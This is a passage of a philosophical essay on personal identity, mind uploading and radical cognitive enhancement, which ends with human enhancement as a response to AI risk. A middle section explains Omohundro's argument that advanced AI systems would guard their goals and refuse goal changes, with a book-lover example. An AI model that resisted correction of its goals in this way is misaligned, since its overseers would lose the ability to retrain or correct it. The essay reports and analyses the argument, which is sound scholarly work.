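The woman who had to give up her seizure implant felt that she had lost part of herself, but nobody doubted that she was the same person after it was removed. Bigger changes would make this less obvious. Someone who wants a far better mind for her own sake gets what she wanted only if she still exists afterwards to use it. If the enhancement replaces her with a different, cleverer person, that person will finish what she started.

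When people say they are not the same person since a divorce, they mean that one person has changed a lot. A perfect replica can be exactly like the original and still be a separate thing. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson writes that if Martians made an exact duplicate of the Rosetta Stone today, there would be two stones, and only one of them would date from the second century BC.

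### Three accounts of survival

Olson thinks that people are material things, and most likely animals. The animal you see in the mirror has exactly your size, weight and temperature. On this account, you remain the same person as long as the same living body continues, whatever happens to your memories. This means that you were once an embryo, although an embryo remembers nothing. An animal can replace its matter bit by bit, as people do by eating and breathing, but not all at once. Olson remarks that nobody can send a dog by telegraph. The same is true of a brain, which is what a few philosophers say a person is.

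The main rival account began with John Locke, who tied a person's identity to memory. Thomas Reid objected in 1785 with an example that Schneider (2008), in *Future Minds*, puts to modern transhumanists. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. He becomes an officer who captures an enemy flag and still remembers the flogging. In old age he is a general who remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. If memory determines identity, the boy is the officer and the officer is the general, but the boy is not the general, which is a contradiction. Later versions avoid this by appealing to psychological continuity, the overlapping chains of memory, intention and character that link one stage of a life to the next. The general then counts as the same person as the boy because the officer connects them.

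Derek Parfit broadly accepted psychological continuity as an account of identity, but argued that identity is not what matters in survival. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, explains this by comparing people with nations. Historians can find out how much of England's population, law and culture survived the Norman Conquest of 1066. Once they know that, they have nothing left to discover about whether it was still the same nation, and can only decide whether to call it that. If people are like nations, it makes sense to care to some degree about whether your memories and plans carry on, but not about the further question of whether the person who has them is you.

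### Three operations on an engineer

The accounts give different answers when someone alters a mind. For example, three things could happen to the engineer who wanted a bracket. She might receive a small implant every year for thirty years, each improving her thinking but disrupting a little of what was there before. Surgeons might instead make all thirty changes in one night. Or a machine might scan her brain without harming it, and a computer then run a program with all her memories while she goes home.

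| Account | Thirty small enhancements | One large enhancement | Upload while she lives on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same living body | She survives | She survives | She goes home, and the upload is someone new |
| Psychological continuity | She survives through a chain of small steps | It depends how much carries over | Both have a claim to be her, but they can't both be |
| Parfit | What matters fades gradually | Some of what matters survives | What matters survives twice |

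On the view that the engineer is an animal, an implant in her brain threatens her survival no more than a pacemaker would. This perhaps makes survival too easy, since she would also survive an operation that erased all her memories. The view becomes unclear only if implants gradually replace her whole nervous system, because at some point there may be no living animal left.

The speed of the change matters more on the psychological account. Suppose each implant preserves a random 95% of a person's remaining original memories and traits, so that she has about 21% of them after thirty implants. If she must keep at least half from one stage to the next to survive, she survives thirty small operations but not a single operation that makes all the changes at once, even if she ends up with the same mind either way. This difference matters less on Parfit's view, because about a fifth of the direct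 connections remain in both cases.

Uploading causes the most trouble for this account. The woman at home and the program in the computer are both psychologically continuous with the engineer, but one person can't be identical to two. Defenders usually add that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. Olson points out that uploading the engineer from a harmless scan would then end her existence. The woman who left the clinic would be a new person with false memories, and she would notice nothing. For all we know, someone could be secretly scanning and uploading any of us now, ending our existence in the same way.

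A defender of this account could answer that she continues as the woman who still has her body. But on this account she could have moved to the computer if the scan had destroyed her brain, so her body was not supposed to be essential. Olson objects that defenders treat her body as relevant only when they need to save the theory.

Parfit drew a different lesson from branching. If one upload would be as good for the engineer as ordinary survival, he argued, adding a second can't make the result as bad as death: "How can a double success be a failure?" Neither of the two uploads would be her, so he concluded that the value of a single upload doesn't depend on its being her.

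### Schneider's argument against the pattern view

Transhumanists want to use technology to free people from human limits such as ageing and death. Many of them hold a version of the psychological account. Ray Kurzweil observes that the molecules in his neurons change within a month, and compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. Schneider calls this view patternism, and argues against it in five steps:

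1. A person is a pattern, namely the way her senses, attention, memory and reasoning process information.
2. She therefore survives an alteration only if her pattern does.
3. Radical enhancement changes the pattern, and the view has no rule for how much change is too much.
4. An upload preserves the pattern, but a machine can copy a pattern, and a copy of a person is not that person.
5. The pattern view therefore guarantees survival neither to the radically enhanced nor to the uploaded.

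In support of the third step, Schneider notes that only the extreme cases are clear. Erasing someone's childhood would destroy much of her pattern, while repairing her ageing cells would not affect it. Deleting bad chess habits, erasing a failed relationship from memory, or adding a new sense such as echolocation is harder to judge. The route to superintelligence may consist almost entirely of these unclear cases, and Schneider warns that it may be "the technophile's alluring path to suicide".

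These cases reveal a gap in the pattern view but don't show that enhancement kills anyone. Many useful concepts lack exact boundaries. Doctors can tell a child from an adult, for example, without naming the day when childhood ends. But someone deciding whether to have an operation would want a clearer answer about whether they would still be the same person afterwards.

In *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (Nautilus, 2019), Schneider illustrates the copying step with Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to transfer his mind to an android. He lies in the scanner looking forward to his new life. When the scan ends, he is still in his old body and still dying, while an android with his memories begins the life he paid for.

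Jake's case shows that the copy isn't the original when both exist. In *Future Minds*, Schneider extends the conclusion to an astronaut whose brain the scan destroys. If the copy would not have been her had she lived, it isn't her when she dies, because whether somebody else is alive can't determine who a person is. Anyone who adds a ban on branching to the pattern view has to reject this last claim, since on their view whether the copy is the astronaut depends on whether the original still exists. That view is strange but not contradictory, so Schneider's argument shows a difficulty for the pattern view but doesn't refute every form of it.

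A supporter of patternism could also require a person to follow an unbroken path through space and time. Jake would then be the dying man, which is the answer most readers would give. But the android could never be Jake, even if the scan had killed him, so the company would be selling replacements instead of survival.

Olson illustrates the problem by imagining two societies devoted to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who died in 1951. Both have a scan of his brain. The British society wants to question a replica about his work, because its members think the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real man, to attract tourists. But both would have to run the scan on a computer, and nothing they could do differently would give the Austrians the original and the British a copy.

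If a person is a pattern, this puzzle disappears, because both computers contain Wittgenstein, just as two volumes can contain *Moby-Dick*. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if minds are abstract objects, in which case a person could have many instances, as a book has many copies. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* also uses the distinction between a type and its instances to allow a person to branch. But Olson doubts that a person could be a pattern. When people move chairs from a square into a circle, the chairs have a new pattern, but the square pattern itself hasn't changed. People do change, since they fall asleep and wake up, so a person could at most be a thing that has a pattern. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, object similarly that a program, like an equation, has no location and causes nothing, whereas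 people do things at particular times and places.

Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, thinks much of the difficulty comes from treating identity and change as incompatible. He prefers to regard living organisms as processes. A process consists of change, so change alone does not destroy its identity. But this view gives little support to the hope of surviving an upload, because the process is a body that builds, organises and regulates itself. He finds it hard to imagine how a machine that depends on factories and power grids could do the same.

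### Replacing the brain piece by piece

David Chalmers, who wrote about Otto's notebook with Andy Clark, has argued that a person could survive uploading if it happened gradually. As Weir reports the argument, surgeons replace 1% of the engineer's brain with a silicon circuit that does the same job. She surely survives that, because otherwise the ordinary death of brain cells might be killing people without anyone noticing. The same reasoning applies to each further 1%, so she also survives the hundredth replacement. Chalmers then argues that if she survives when the process takes years, she should also survive when it takes minutes or happens all at once.

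Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since people survive comparable head injuries, but it doesn't follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Unlike the bricks, the silicon circuits in Chalmers's argument keep the brain working as before. That makes the argument persuasive to someone who already believes that a person goes wherever the brain's functions go, but that belief is what Chalmers set out to prove.

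Chalmers adds that the engineer's family would go on treating her as the same person and that, if silicon can support consciousness, her stream of consciousness would never stop. But her family would treat a perfect impostor the same way. An unbroken stream doesn't settle the matter either, since one person's experience might follow another's without a gap.

Schneider uses almost the same story to reach the opposite conclusion. She is confident that a patient with entirely artificial neurons would be a replica, like the astronaut's copy, and asks at what percentage of replacement the original patient disappeared. It seems absurd that a few cells could make the difference, and she attributes this problem to the pattern view. She reasons backwards from the final result, whereas Chalmers starts from his confidence that the patient survives the first operation. Neither can point to a step where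 anything important happens, which is what Parfit would expect if there were no deep fact about identity to find.

Gradual replacement has one advantage over scanning. Olson notes that it is much harder to invent a case where gradual replacement produces two equally good candidates for being the original person, or where nobody could tell whether the person was moved or copied. But he doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading and reject sudden uploading, because they would need to explain why the speed matters so much.

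### One person becoming two

Others accept branching instead of trying to prevent it. Michael Cerullo, whose theory Weir mentions, starts from real brain surgery. Patients can survive the removal of either half of the brain. Another operation treats severe epilepsy by cutting most of the connections between the halves, and some tests suggest that each half then has its own stream of consciousness. Since either half could have continued the patient's consciousness alone, Cerullo argues that both do after this operation. In his view, consciousness can continue in any successor with at least half of the original mind's structure, so the engineer should expect both to go home and to wake up in the computer.

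Carboncopies' *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* defends the same idea against the common assumption that her stream of consciousness would stay in her brain and a new one would start in the machine.

This theory avoids the absurd conclusion that a harmless scan kills the engineer, but it creates a logical problem. If she is both the woman at home and the upload, then the woman at home is the upload, even though the two are doing different things. Cerullo avoids this problem by asking only about continuity of consciousness, not strict identity. But this continuity can hold between one person and two successors, which makes it very close to what Parfit said matters instead of identity. Weir finds William Bauer's criticisms of the theory persuasive.

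The philosopher David Lewis kept strict identity by holding that a person is a series of stages and that two people can share their early stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. On his view, two people entered the scanner and both survived. One drawback is that any number of people might be sitting in your chair now, depending on how many splits happen later.

Another drawback concerns what these people should want. Suppose someone makes two uploads and later destroys the second computer. The person who ended up on it no longer exists, but the first upload is still psychologically continuous with her because it shares her early life. Her hopes would therefore depend on whether she cared about continuity or about herself. Lewis conceded that on his theory she could rationally hope only for continuity.

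Olson nevertheless thinks that a theory of stages may be the best defence of uploading. In the form he describes, any collection of stages makes up an object, so an object can pass from a brain to a computer. But this makes the move far too easy, because the theory also implies that some object consists of Olson until midnight and his computer after midnight, even if nothing is uploaded.

### Growing up as a precedent

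The worry about identity goes back at least to Aristotle, who thought that you can't wish for your friend to become a god, because your friend wouldn't be there to benefit. Walker (2008) points out in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection* that this could also undermine consent. A competent adult may take risks with her own brain, but she can't consent to them for someone else. If the posthuman who wakes up is a new person, that person never consented, and the operation is morally more like engineering an embryo than like cosmetic surgery.

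Walker replies that people already survive enormous changes. A fertilised egg becomes an adult so slowly that nobody notices a difference from one day to the next. If only slow change preserves identity, a person could still become posthuman through many small operations, though not overnight. He then questions whether the change has to be slow. He imagines islanders whose two-day-old babies turn into adults overnight, already speaking the language and knowing the customs. It would seem odd to tell the islanders that all their babies die at two days old. Caterpillars also change drastically.

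Bostrom uses a comparison with growing up to argue that becoming posthuman could be good for the person who changes. This is a stronger claim than that posthuman lives would be good. If the standard for remaining the same person is loose enough that an infant survives growing up, then an adult could survive a change no more profound than that. If the standard is so strict that neither survives, then losing your identity in that sense isn't bad for you, since we don't think it is bad for a child to grow up.

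The comparison works best where the living body continues. An infant and the adult she becomes are the same animal, and so are the islander's baby and the adult the next morning. An engineer with thirty implants is still the same animal, but a program in a data centre is not. The precedent therefore supports the claim that someone remains the same person after implants and drugs much better than it supports the same claim about uploading.

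Bostrom is most confident that someone who lived a longer healthy life would remain the same person. If a scientist stopped his ageing while he slept, he would worry that the treatment might fail, not that he would cease to exist if it worked. Walter Glannon had argued that nobody could remain the same person for 200 years, because memories and plans don't reach that far. Bostrom replies that he can think of projects that would take him centuries, and that better memory might preserve the past. He also points out that a condemned man due to die tomorrow may be pardoned and live another forty years. The pardon makes his life expectancy 14,610 times as long, but nobody thinks it makes him a different person.

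Bostrom thinks that whether a person survives radical changes to her thinking and emotion depends on how they happen. The case for survival is strongest, in his view, if the changes are gradual, add abilities without taking any away, and leave her able to use her old ones. It also helps if she freely chooses every step, keeps her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and can see the change as part of her own life story. He doesn't require all of this, since nobody sets such a high standard for emigrating or changing religion. The engineer's small implants could meet most of his conditions. The single large operation fails at least one of them, and gives her no chance to stop halfway if she dislikes the changes.

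To explain why someone might want to become posthuman, Bostrom imagines a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. A traveller climbs the ridge and sees forests, lakes and the sea. The tribe would be foolish to assume that everything worth having is in the valley. Still, becoming posthuman might be bad for a particular person. If a man's most important commitment is to respect his wife's deepest wishes, and one of them is that he remain human, he could gain new abilities and still be worse off overall.

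### Would a posthuman remember being you?

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that growing up is a misleading precedent for radical enhancement, which could cut people off from their own past. John Danaher sets out Agar's argument as a series of premises in an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). A person's memories of her own life are integral to who she is. The brain stores only outlines of these memories and fills them in with present knowledge, skills and interests. Radical enhancement would change those resources so much that she might no longer be able, or at least willing, to reconstruct the memories.

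Agar's medical example is Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar suspects that Reagan kept the outlines of many memories but had lost the background knowledge he needed to fill them in. A posthuman would have ample mental resources to do this, but no interest. Danaher, for example, was proud of having cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, but an enhanced Danaher might find the ride as trivial as a walk in the park and not worth remembering.

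Much depends on whether the posthuman can't remember the ride or just doesn't bother to. If she could recall it whenever she liked, the psychological connection would still exist, and she would be the same person, only bored by her past. The argument is stronger as a claim about what makes future life worth having, as Agar says in his reply, *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles* (2014). A future in which nothing you now love seems to matter is less valuable to you, whether or not the person living it is you. Agar also claims only that radical enhancement risks producing such a future, not that it must.

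Agar's objection to the comparison with childhood concerns who has the authority to make final decisions about a life. Parents don't let an eight-year-old marry or join the army, however good her reasons, because the adult she becomes may reject the decision. He thinks adults do have this authority, but an adult who expects to become posthuman is like a child again, because a wiser successor may judge her marriage or her love of Jane Austen worthless. She also has no posthuman parents to guide her. If she expects further enhancement at every stage, she may never reach one where her decisions are final.

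In *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), Danaher replies that Agar defines adulthood as the stage with final authority, and so comes close to assuming that no later stage could be better. Danaher adds that once a few people had been enhanced, they could guide others. He also sees no reason why the change couldn't be gradual, with strong links between the stages. Agar answers that dementia can be gradual too, and people are still right to resist it. This counters the idea that any change is acceptable if it is slow, but dementia takes away abilities, whereas Bostrom's ideal enhancement only adds them.

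Danaher thinks his most serious objection is that Agar compares enhancement with a comfortable human life. For a dying person, the alternative is death, and even a small chance of surviving as a posthuman might be worth taking. Agar agrees that someone should jump from a car heading for a cliff, but he would still rather survive as a moderately enhanced human, if medicine can offer that.

### The dilemma

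Weir thinks transhumanists rely on two incompatible views of identity. Imagine surgeons are about to replace half your brain with silicon. Someone will wake up with many of your memories, but will it be you? It feels as though there must be a definite answer. On the non-reductive view there is one, because your identity is a fact beyond all the facts about your body and mind, as it would be if you had an indivisible soul. On the reductive view, there are only physical and psychological connections between you and the person who wakes up, and when these hold only in part, the question may have no answer.

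People usually want to become posthuman because they hope to escape death and enjoy a much better life themselves. Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is signed by the reader's possible future self. If Parfit is right, this special concern for your own future makes sense only on the non-reductive view. But the usual reason for thinking that you could survive uploading is a reductive view, on which survival only requires preserving certain information, such as your memories and values. Weir argues that transhumanists need both views, the non-reductive one to explain why their own survival matters so much and the reductive one to explain how they could easily survive uploading.

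Someone could keep the reductive view and deny that it makes survival unimportant. Ernest Sosa argues by analogy that a person who loves cubes shouldn't stop loving them on learning that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. Weir replies that a person who values amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably lose interest when she learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. Which comparison fits depends on why people care about surviving. The amethyst comparison fits better if they care because they believe in something like a soul, but many people who have never believed in souls are still afraid of dying.

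Parfit's conclusion also applies to everyone, not just people who hope to be uploaded. On the reductive view, the engineer's link to herself tomorrow morning is only bodily and psychological continuity. A transhumanist could therefore say that the engineer has as much reason to care about a faithful upload as about herself tomorrow. Weir replies that this concern is modest and shrinks as the connections weaken. Someone who cares about the connections should want enhancements that preserve as many of them as possible, and avoid the most radical ones.

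The alternative is to accept the non-reductive view and hope that you go along with your upgraded brain, though nobody knows how to check whether you have. Weir observes that transhumanists have to rely on engineers for safe passage, where religious believers can trust God to bring them to the next world. Turner and Schneider expect a copy to believe sincerely that it is the original, so asking the patient would not help. They want regulators to make sellers of brain enhancements tell customers about the dispute over identity, just as drug companies have to disclose medical risks.

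### Giving up self-interest

Transhumanists could avoid the dilemma by no longer promising people that they will survive. Weir quotes Bostrom's remark that "we can value other things than ourselves", and that it might be enough if some parts of us flourished. The engineer could then want the upload to exist because it would continue her memories and plans, whether or not it was her.

Weir doubts that many people would find this attractive. He would rather live on through children and philosophy articles than leave behind digital replicas, which he finds unsettling. If he is right, few people would act on the new motive, but that doesn't show the motive is mistaken. People already work for results they won't live to see, and founders of hospitals usually accept that others will treat the patients.

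His other objection is that anyone who values the connections for their own sake should again prefer cautious enhancements. This is a fair objection to someone who wants to keep as much of her present mind as possible, but a weaker one to someone who wants a disease cured or a theorem proved and would accept any successor able to do it. Turner and Schneider mention people who think there is no self to preserve and who could choose enhancements for the happiness of future beings.

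This escape works, but it gives up much of what made transhumanism appealing. Bostrom has called it morally urgent to develop the technology because 150,000 people die every day. If an upload is only a successor, it doesn't save any of them. Walker's worry about consent also applies again, because the engineer would be creating a new person with a demanding job already assigned. And if she only wants the work to continue, a gifted student or an AI with the same aims might do just as well as a successor made from her brain.

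## Is keeping the same goals the same as remaining the same person?

A gifted student who took over the engineer's work would carry on her goals without being her. To see how goals and identity can vary separately, suppose a chemist has spent ten years looking for a better battery material. A year from now, her laboratory could be in any of four situations:

| | The laboratory still seeks a battery | The laboratory seeks something else |
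|---|---|---|
| **The same chemist runs it** | She comes back from holiday and carries on | After a religious conversion, she works on water filters for the poor |
| **Someone else runs it** | Her successor, or an agent following her instructions, carries on | Her successor develops perfumes |

We identify an optimiser by what it aims at, so if the goal stays the same, the same search continues whoever is in charge. A carmaker waiting for the chemist's battery cares only about that. Her husband cares whether she is still the same person. We usually identify a person by her body or by psychological continuity, of which her goals are only one part, so she is still his wife after the conversion changes her goals.

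### Why an optimiser guards its goals

A goal-directed system has a reason to stay in the left-hand column. Omohundro (2007) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change unless their designers took steps to prevent this. Such a system compares actions, including changes to its own program, by how well the results would score on its current ranking.

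In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. Suppose the agent can see this coming. It expects to save a thousand books if it stays as it is and to burn a thousand if it changes. The book-burner would be perfectly content with the ashes, but the book-lover makes the decision, using this rule:

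accept the change only if U<sub>now</sub>(future with the change) > U<sub>now</sub>(future without it)

Here U<sub>now</sub> is the score on the agent's present ranking. The book-lover compares −1,000 with +1,000 and refuses. If the arsonist had instead offered it faster reading that would help it save more books, it would accept. The same rule leads a system to seek greater ability and to resist changes to its goals.

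The rule does allow a system to change its goals when this serves its present goal, and Omohundro mentions three unusual cases. A system's goal might refer to the goal stored inside it. A system short of memory might delete parts of its ranking that it never expects to use. In a conflict, a system might make itself value revenge, even when revenge leaves it worse off, and show its enemy the new program as a deterrent.

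### Why people seek experiences that will change them

Omohundro's argument applies best to a system with a clear ranking of outcomes and a good idea of how each change would affect them. People often have neither, and many seek experiences that will change what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches you something you couldn't learn any other way and also changes the standards by which you judge it. Becoming a parent is an example. A woman who loves her quiet evenings may see little reason to have a child, but if she has one, she may be unable to imagine preferring the evenings. Paul asks whether she should choose by the preferences she has now or by those she would have afterwards.

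In *Destiny and Desire*, Blackford (2021) applies this question to enhancement. He thinks people can make such choices because their present values already include some openness to different values. Someone who sets out to become an expert on classical music wants to acquire tastes she lacks. Her choice satisfies Omohundro's rule because the change serves a goal she already has. An AI could also have such a goal if its designers made it rank futures partly by what it would learn to value. The book-lover resists change because its ranking covers only books.

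Blackford borrows the philosopher Agnes Callard's distinction between aspiration and adventure. A medical student aspires to be a doctor. She has watched doctors at work and has a rough idea of what she will come to care about. A young American who travels around Europe to "find herself" is having an adventure, since she doesn't know what she will find. Radical enhancement would be a high-risk adventure, because nobody has yet been through it and can guide others.

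Foresight can also prevent good changes. Blackford suggests that if our ancestors could have predicted the future better, they might have blocked changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos. But those changes gave us the values we judge them by, so Paul's question should make us wary of our approval.

### Small steps towards a place you would have refused to go

Suppose the engineer can have one implant a year. Each makes her better at her job but also shifts some of her concern from her friends to her work. She starts with 70 points of concern for her friends and 30 for her work. Each implant moves five points, which she finds acceptable, but at the start she would refuse any change that left her friends with fewer than 50. After the first operation, her friends have 65 points. She doesn't miss the lost five, is glad she had the implant, and is willing to shift another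 five. After ten operations, her friends have 20 points and her work has 80.

She approved of each operation after she had it, and nobody deceived her. Yet at the start she would have refused to become the woman she ended up as. Her approval is weak evidence that the changes were good, because each operation altered her standards as well as her skill. On the psychological account, she is the same person throughout because each step is small, but taking small steps does nothing to keep her goals the same.

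She could measure every change against her original 70 points, which would allow four operations. But when she reached 50 she would see no reason to stop, so she would need something to enforce the limit, such as a clinic instructed to turn her away. If she can't arrange that and can see where the series leads, she may have to refuse even the first implant, although she would have liked it on its own.

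A fixed limit also prevents good changes. If she had set one when she was eight, it might have protected her love of toys.

### Should we accept the verdict of an enhanced judge?

Agar's comparison with childhood applies only to adults who expect to become posthuman. He argues that an adult with no such plan could be justified in rejecting the authority of an enhanced judge who declared her love for her husband worthless. He doesn't regard posthumans or chimpanzees as inferior, but he thinks that, given what he values, becoming either would be a mistake for him.

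This seems to favour the less informed judge. If better information gives the adult authority over the child, it should also give the enhanced judge authority over the adult. Agar can answer that the child wants to grow up and the adult doesn't want to be posthuman. But this doesn't help someone who is still deciding, because she would have to decide before she knew whose judgment should guide her.

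It matters whether the enhanced judge knows more than the engineer or just values different things. If the judge told her that her husband had been lying to her for years, she could check this and leave him for her own reasons. But if she would agree with the judge only after surgery had changed what she cares about, then they differ in values rather than information, and Agar's position looks reasonable.

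Some reasons, however, make no sense to a person until she has changed. Nobody can fully explain to an eight-year-old what is good about a marriage, even if she knows all the facts. A posthuman might be unable to explain to us something equally important, and we would have trouble telling whether we were missing a reason or the posthuman merely had different tastes.

### Moderate steps across generations

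In *Weak transhumanism*, Brennan (2023) accepts much of Agar's case against radical enhancement but thinks it applies only to sudden changes. Agar supports moderate enhancement, which takes people to levels within or just beyond the present human range. Brennan proposes repeating it. One generation would receive a moderate improvement and live with it until it became normal, and the next would debate whether to have another. Eventually people would have abilities that look radical to us, although no one would have gone through a radical change.

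But each new child would start without any of the improvements, and giving her all of them as an adult would be a radical change. Brennan therefore wants her to receive some before birth or in early childhood, before she has firm values or lasting memories to lose. Any later enhancement would have to be moderate compared with her own abilities, measured at the age of two or later. If the only next step available is radical, Brennan thinks society should not take it. Brennan makes an exception for someone who has fallen behind and wants to catch up. After a medical assessment and full consent, she could choose to "psychologically euthanise" herself through radical enhancement.

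This plan protects each person from the engineer's fate, but values could still drift from one generation to the next, as hers did from one operation to the next, and the people would change as well. Each generation could stop the enhancements, but it would judge whether to stop by standards that earlier enhancements had helped to form. Brennan concedes that the last generation might take little more interest in us than we take in *Homo erectus*, and suggests seeing this loss as part of progress.

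Values also drift between generations without enhancement, and few people think their great-grandparents should have been able to prevent this. The objection to Brennan is therefore serious only if enhancement would make values change faster or further than they would anyway. Blackford also prefers moderate steps, because they give people repeated chances to reassess.

### Which changes turn someone into a stranger?

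Philosophers who tie identity to the mind have usually emphasised memory. Other people seem to give more weight to moral character, which depends partly on a person's goals. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) tested this in five online experiments with Americans.

In one study, 148 people read about Jim, who has part of his brain replaced after a car accident. Each person read one of five versions of the story, which differed in what Jim lost, if anything. They then rated the statement that the patient was still Jim from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 when Jim lost nothing and 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 both when he lost the memories of his own life and when he lost his desires. When he lost his moral conscience it was 4.8, the only average on the "not Jim" side of the midpoint.

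Another experiment was closer to enhancement. The 209 participants imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait and nothing else, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% (the same person) to 100% (completely different).

| What the pill removed | Average change |
|---|---|
| Moral traits, such as empathy or being a jerk | 61% |
| Personality traits, such as shyness | 52% |
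| Desires and preferences | 40% |
| Memories | 39% |
| Perception, such as colour vision | 38% |

Losing memories of commuting scored 22%, while losing cherished memories of time with parents scored 53%. Losing the wish to be a doctor scored 36%, and losing religious piety scored 52%. By this measure, the chemist's husband might have some reason to feel that his wife had become someone else, especially if the conversion also changed how she treated people.

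The other three experiments had similar results. When 318 people imagined a soul moving into a new body, they expected moral traits to go with it more than memories, by 4.7 to 4.2 on a seven-point scale. When 118 people chose which of two traits would survive reincarnation, they picked honesty 89% of the time it was offered and being smart 38% of the time. The 79 people who imagined meeting a friend after forty years thought that becoming cruel would alter his true self by 71%, compared with 49% for fading childhood memories and 32% for getting better at multitasking. Feldman and Wong successfully repeated the research in 2025, according to *The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's atlas of replications.

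*Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral changes, whether for better or worse, disrupted judgments of identity more than memory loss did. This emphasis on moral traits was weaker or absent in people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy.

*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2015) reports a survey of 248 people, mostly spouses, who were close to someone with a degenerative disease. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often makes people dishonest, tactless or less caring. The other 58 had ALS, which mainly affects movement. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much the patient was "still the same person underneath". The averages were 4.2 for ALS, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases interfered with daily life about equally.

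Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom with the others held constant. Each additional standard deviation of moral change went with an additional 0.73 standard deviations of perceived identity change. Language problems had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. But the same relative rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, and a wife who feels her husband has become a stranger may judge his behaviour more harshly.

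These studies can't settle whether the patient is the same person, because they record how he seems to others. A wife who calls her husband a different man may mean only that he has changed. Wilson, in *Enhancement and Identity*, distinguishes numerical identity, which concerns whether someone survives, from narrative identity, which concerns a person's idea of herself. Most people, unlike philosophers, treat the two as one when they think about enhancement.

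The results suggest which enhancements would feel like losing someone. The engineer's friends would probably still recognise her if she became far cleverer and remained kind. They would be less likely to recognise her if the implants preserved all her memories but removed her interest in other people.

### Enhancing people instead of building superhuman AI

Some people who fear superhuman AI would rather enhance humans, because humans start with human values. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect that if AI companies build superhuman AI, it will kill everyone, because nobody knows how to give it goals that are safe for people. They think this "alignment problem" has a solution, but that today's researchers aren't good enough at telling a real solution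 from one that only seems to work. They think people one or two steps beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they were fooling themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that could solve the alignment problem would already be dangerous, and that people could not check its answer. Enhanced people, they say, would come "pre-aligned", with the same kind of brain and emotions as everybody else. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, they add that people have some chance of telling who is actually kind.

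In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on enhancement, gives a shorter argument that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the risk from AI. He argues that making them less intelligent would not reduce it, and that it would be a strange coincidence if their present intelligence were exactly the safest level. He says this isn't a proof. Someone could also reject the first premise, since less intelligent people might take much longer to build a dangerous AI.

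This strategy requires an enhanced researcher to still care what happens to everyone else, but not to remain the same person. Benson-Tilsen considers reprogenetics the most feasible method. It means selecting or editing the genes of future children, so there is no earlier person to preserve, and the children would acquire their values while growing up, as other children do. Today's most brilliant people are evidence that such children could turn out as decent as anyone else, but not evidence of what would happen at much higher levels of intelligence.

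The danger that values won't survive a large change in ability is greater when the same adult is enhanced repeatedly. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that researchers need only modest enhancement, which should happen slowly. But in *FAQ*, a 2026 defence of reprogenetics, Benson-Tilsen says that enhanced people might develop better methods of enhancement. That could begin a series of enhancements like the engineer's, and somebody would have to decide when to stop.

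Enhanced people would also differ from one another. Ordinary human values include ambition and greed, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that people may reasonably worry about a power grab. They would start by enhancing visibly altruistic people in a well-designed institution. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could restrict access in this way, and thinks trying would be ethically fraught. *HIA and X-risk part 2* considers how enhancement could make things worse. It would raise intelligence but not kindness, and some enhanced people would probably go into AI research, attracted by the puzzles or the money. Research that depends on difficult ideas might then speed up more than regulation, which depends on persuading officials and voters, most of whom would not be enhanced. But Benson-Tilsen also argues that wide access would strengthen the majority who want to restrain reckless researchers.

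Timing may be the most serious difficulty. Benson-Tilsen concedes in the *FAQ* that reprogenetics would be almost useless if the dangerous kind of AI arrived within fifteen years, because the children would still be growing up. He calculates what it would be worth to make the world safe in forty years instead of fifty. If there is a 5% chance each year that such an AI arrives, the gain is the chance that it would have arrived in between:

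0.95<sup>40</sup> − 0.95<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.13 − 0.08 = 0.05

Cutting the risk of extinction by five percentage points would be an enormous benefit. But on the same figures, the AI has an 87% chance of arriving within the forty years, and the calculation assumes that enhancement would then succeed. If the AI had a 10% chance of arriving each year, the gain would fall to about one point. Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI will advance so fast, partly because he thinks AI systems mostly copy abilities from human data and are poor at forming new concepts. AI's progress during 2026 has weakened that reason.

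Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but nobody has a method that clearly works. Adult brains are less flexible than children's, and each experiment might take months or years and provide evidence about only one volunteer. Benson-Tilsen says he would probably join a project to enhance adults if there were one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but otherwise expects the research to take decades.

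Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to shut down frontier AI development, and then to give a large number of enhanced people years or decades to work on alignment. They don't expect enhanced researchers to win a race against AI companies, so their plan depends on somebody else achieving the shutdown first.

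## If posthumans compete, what does the selecting?
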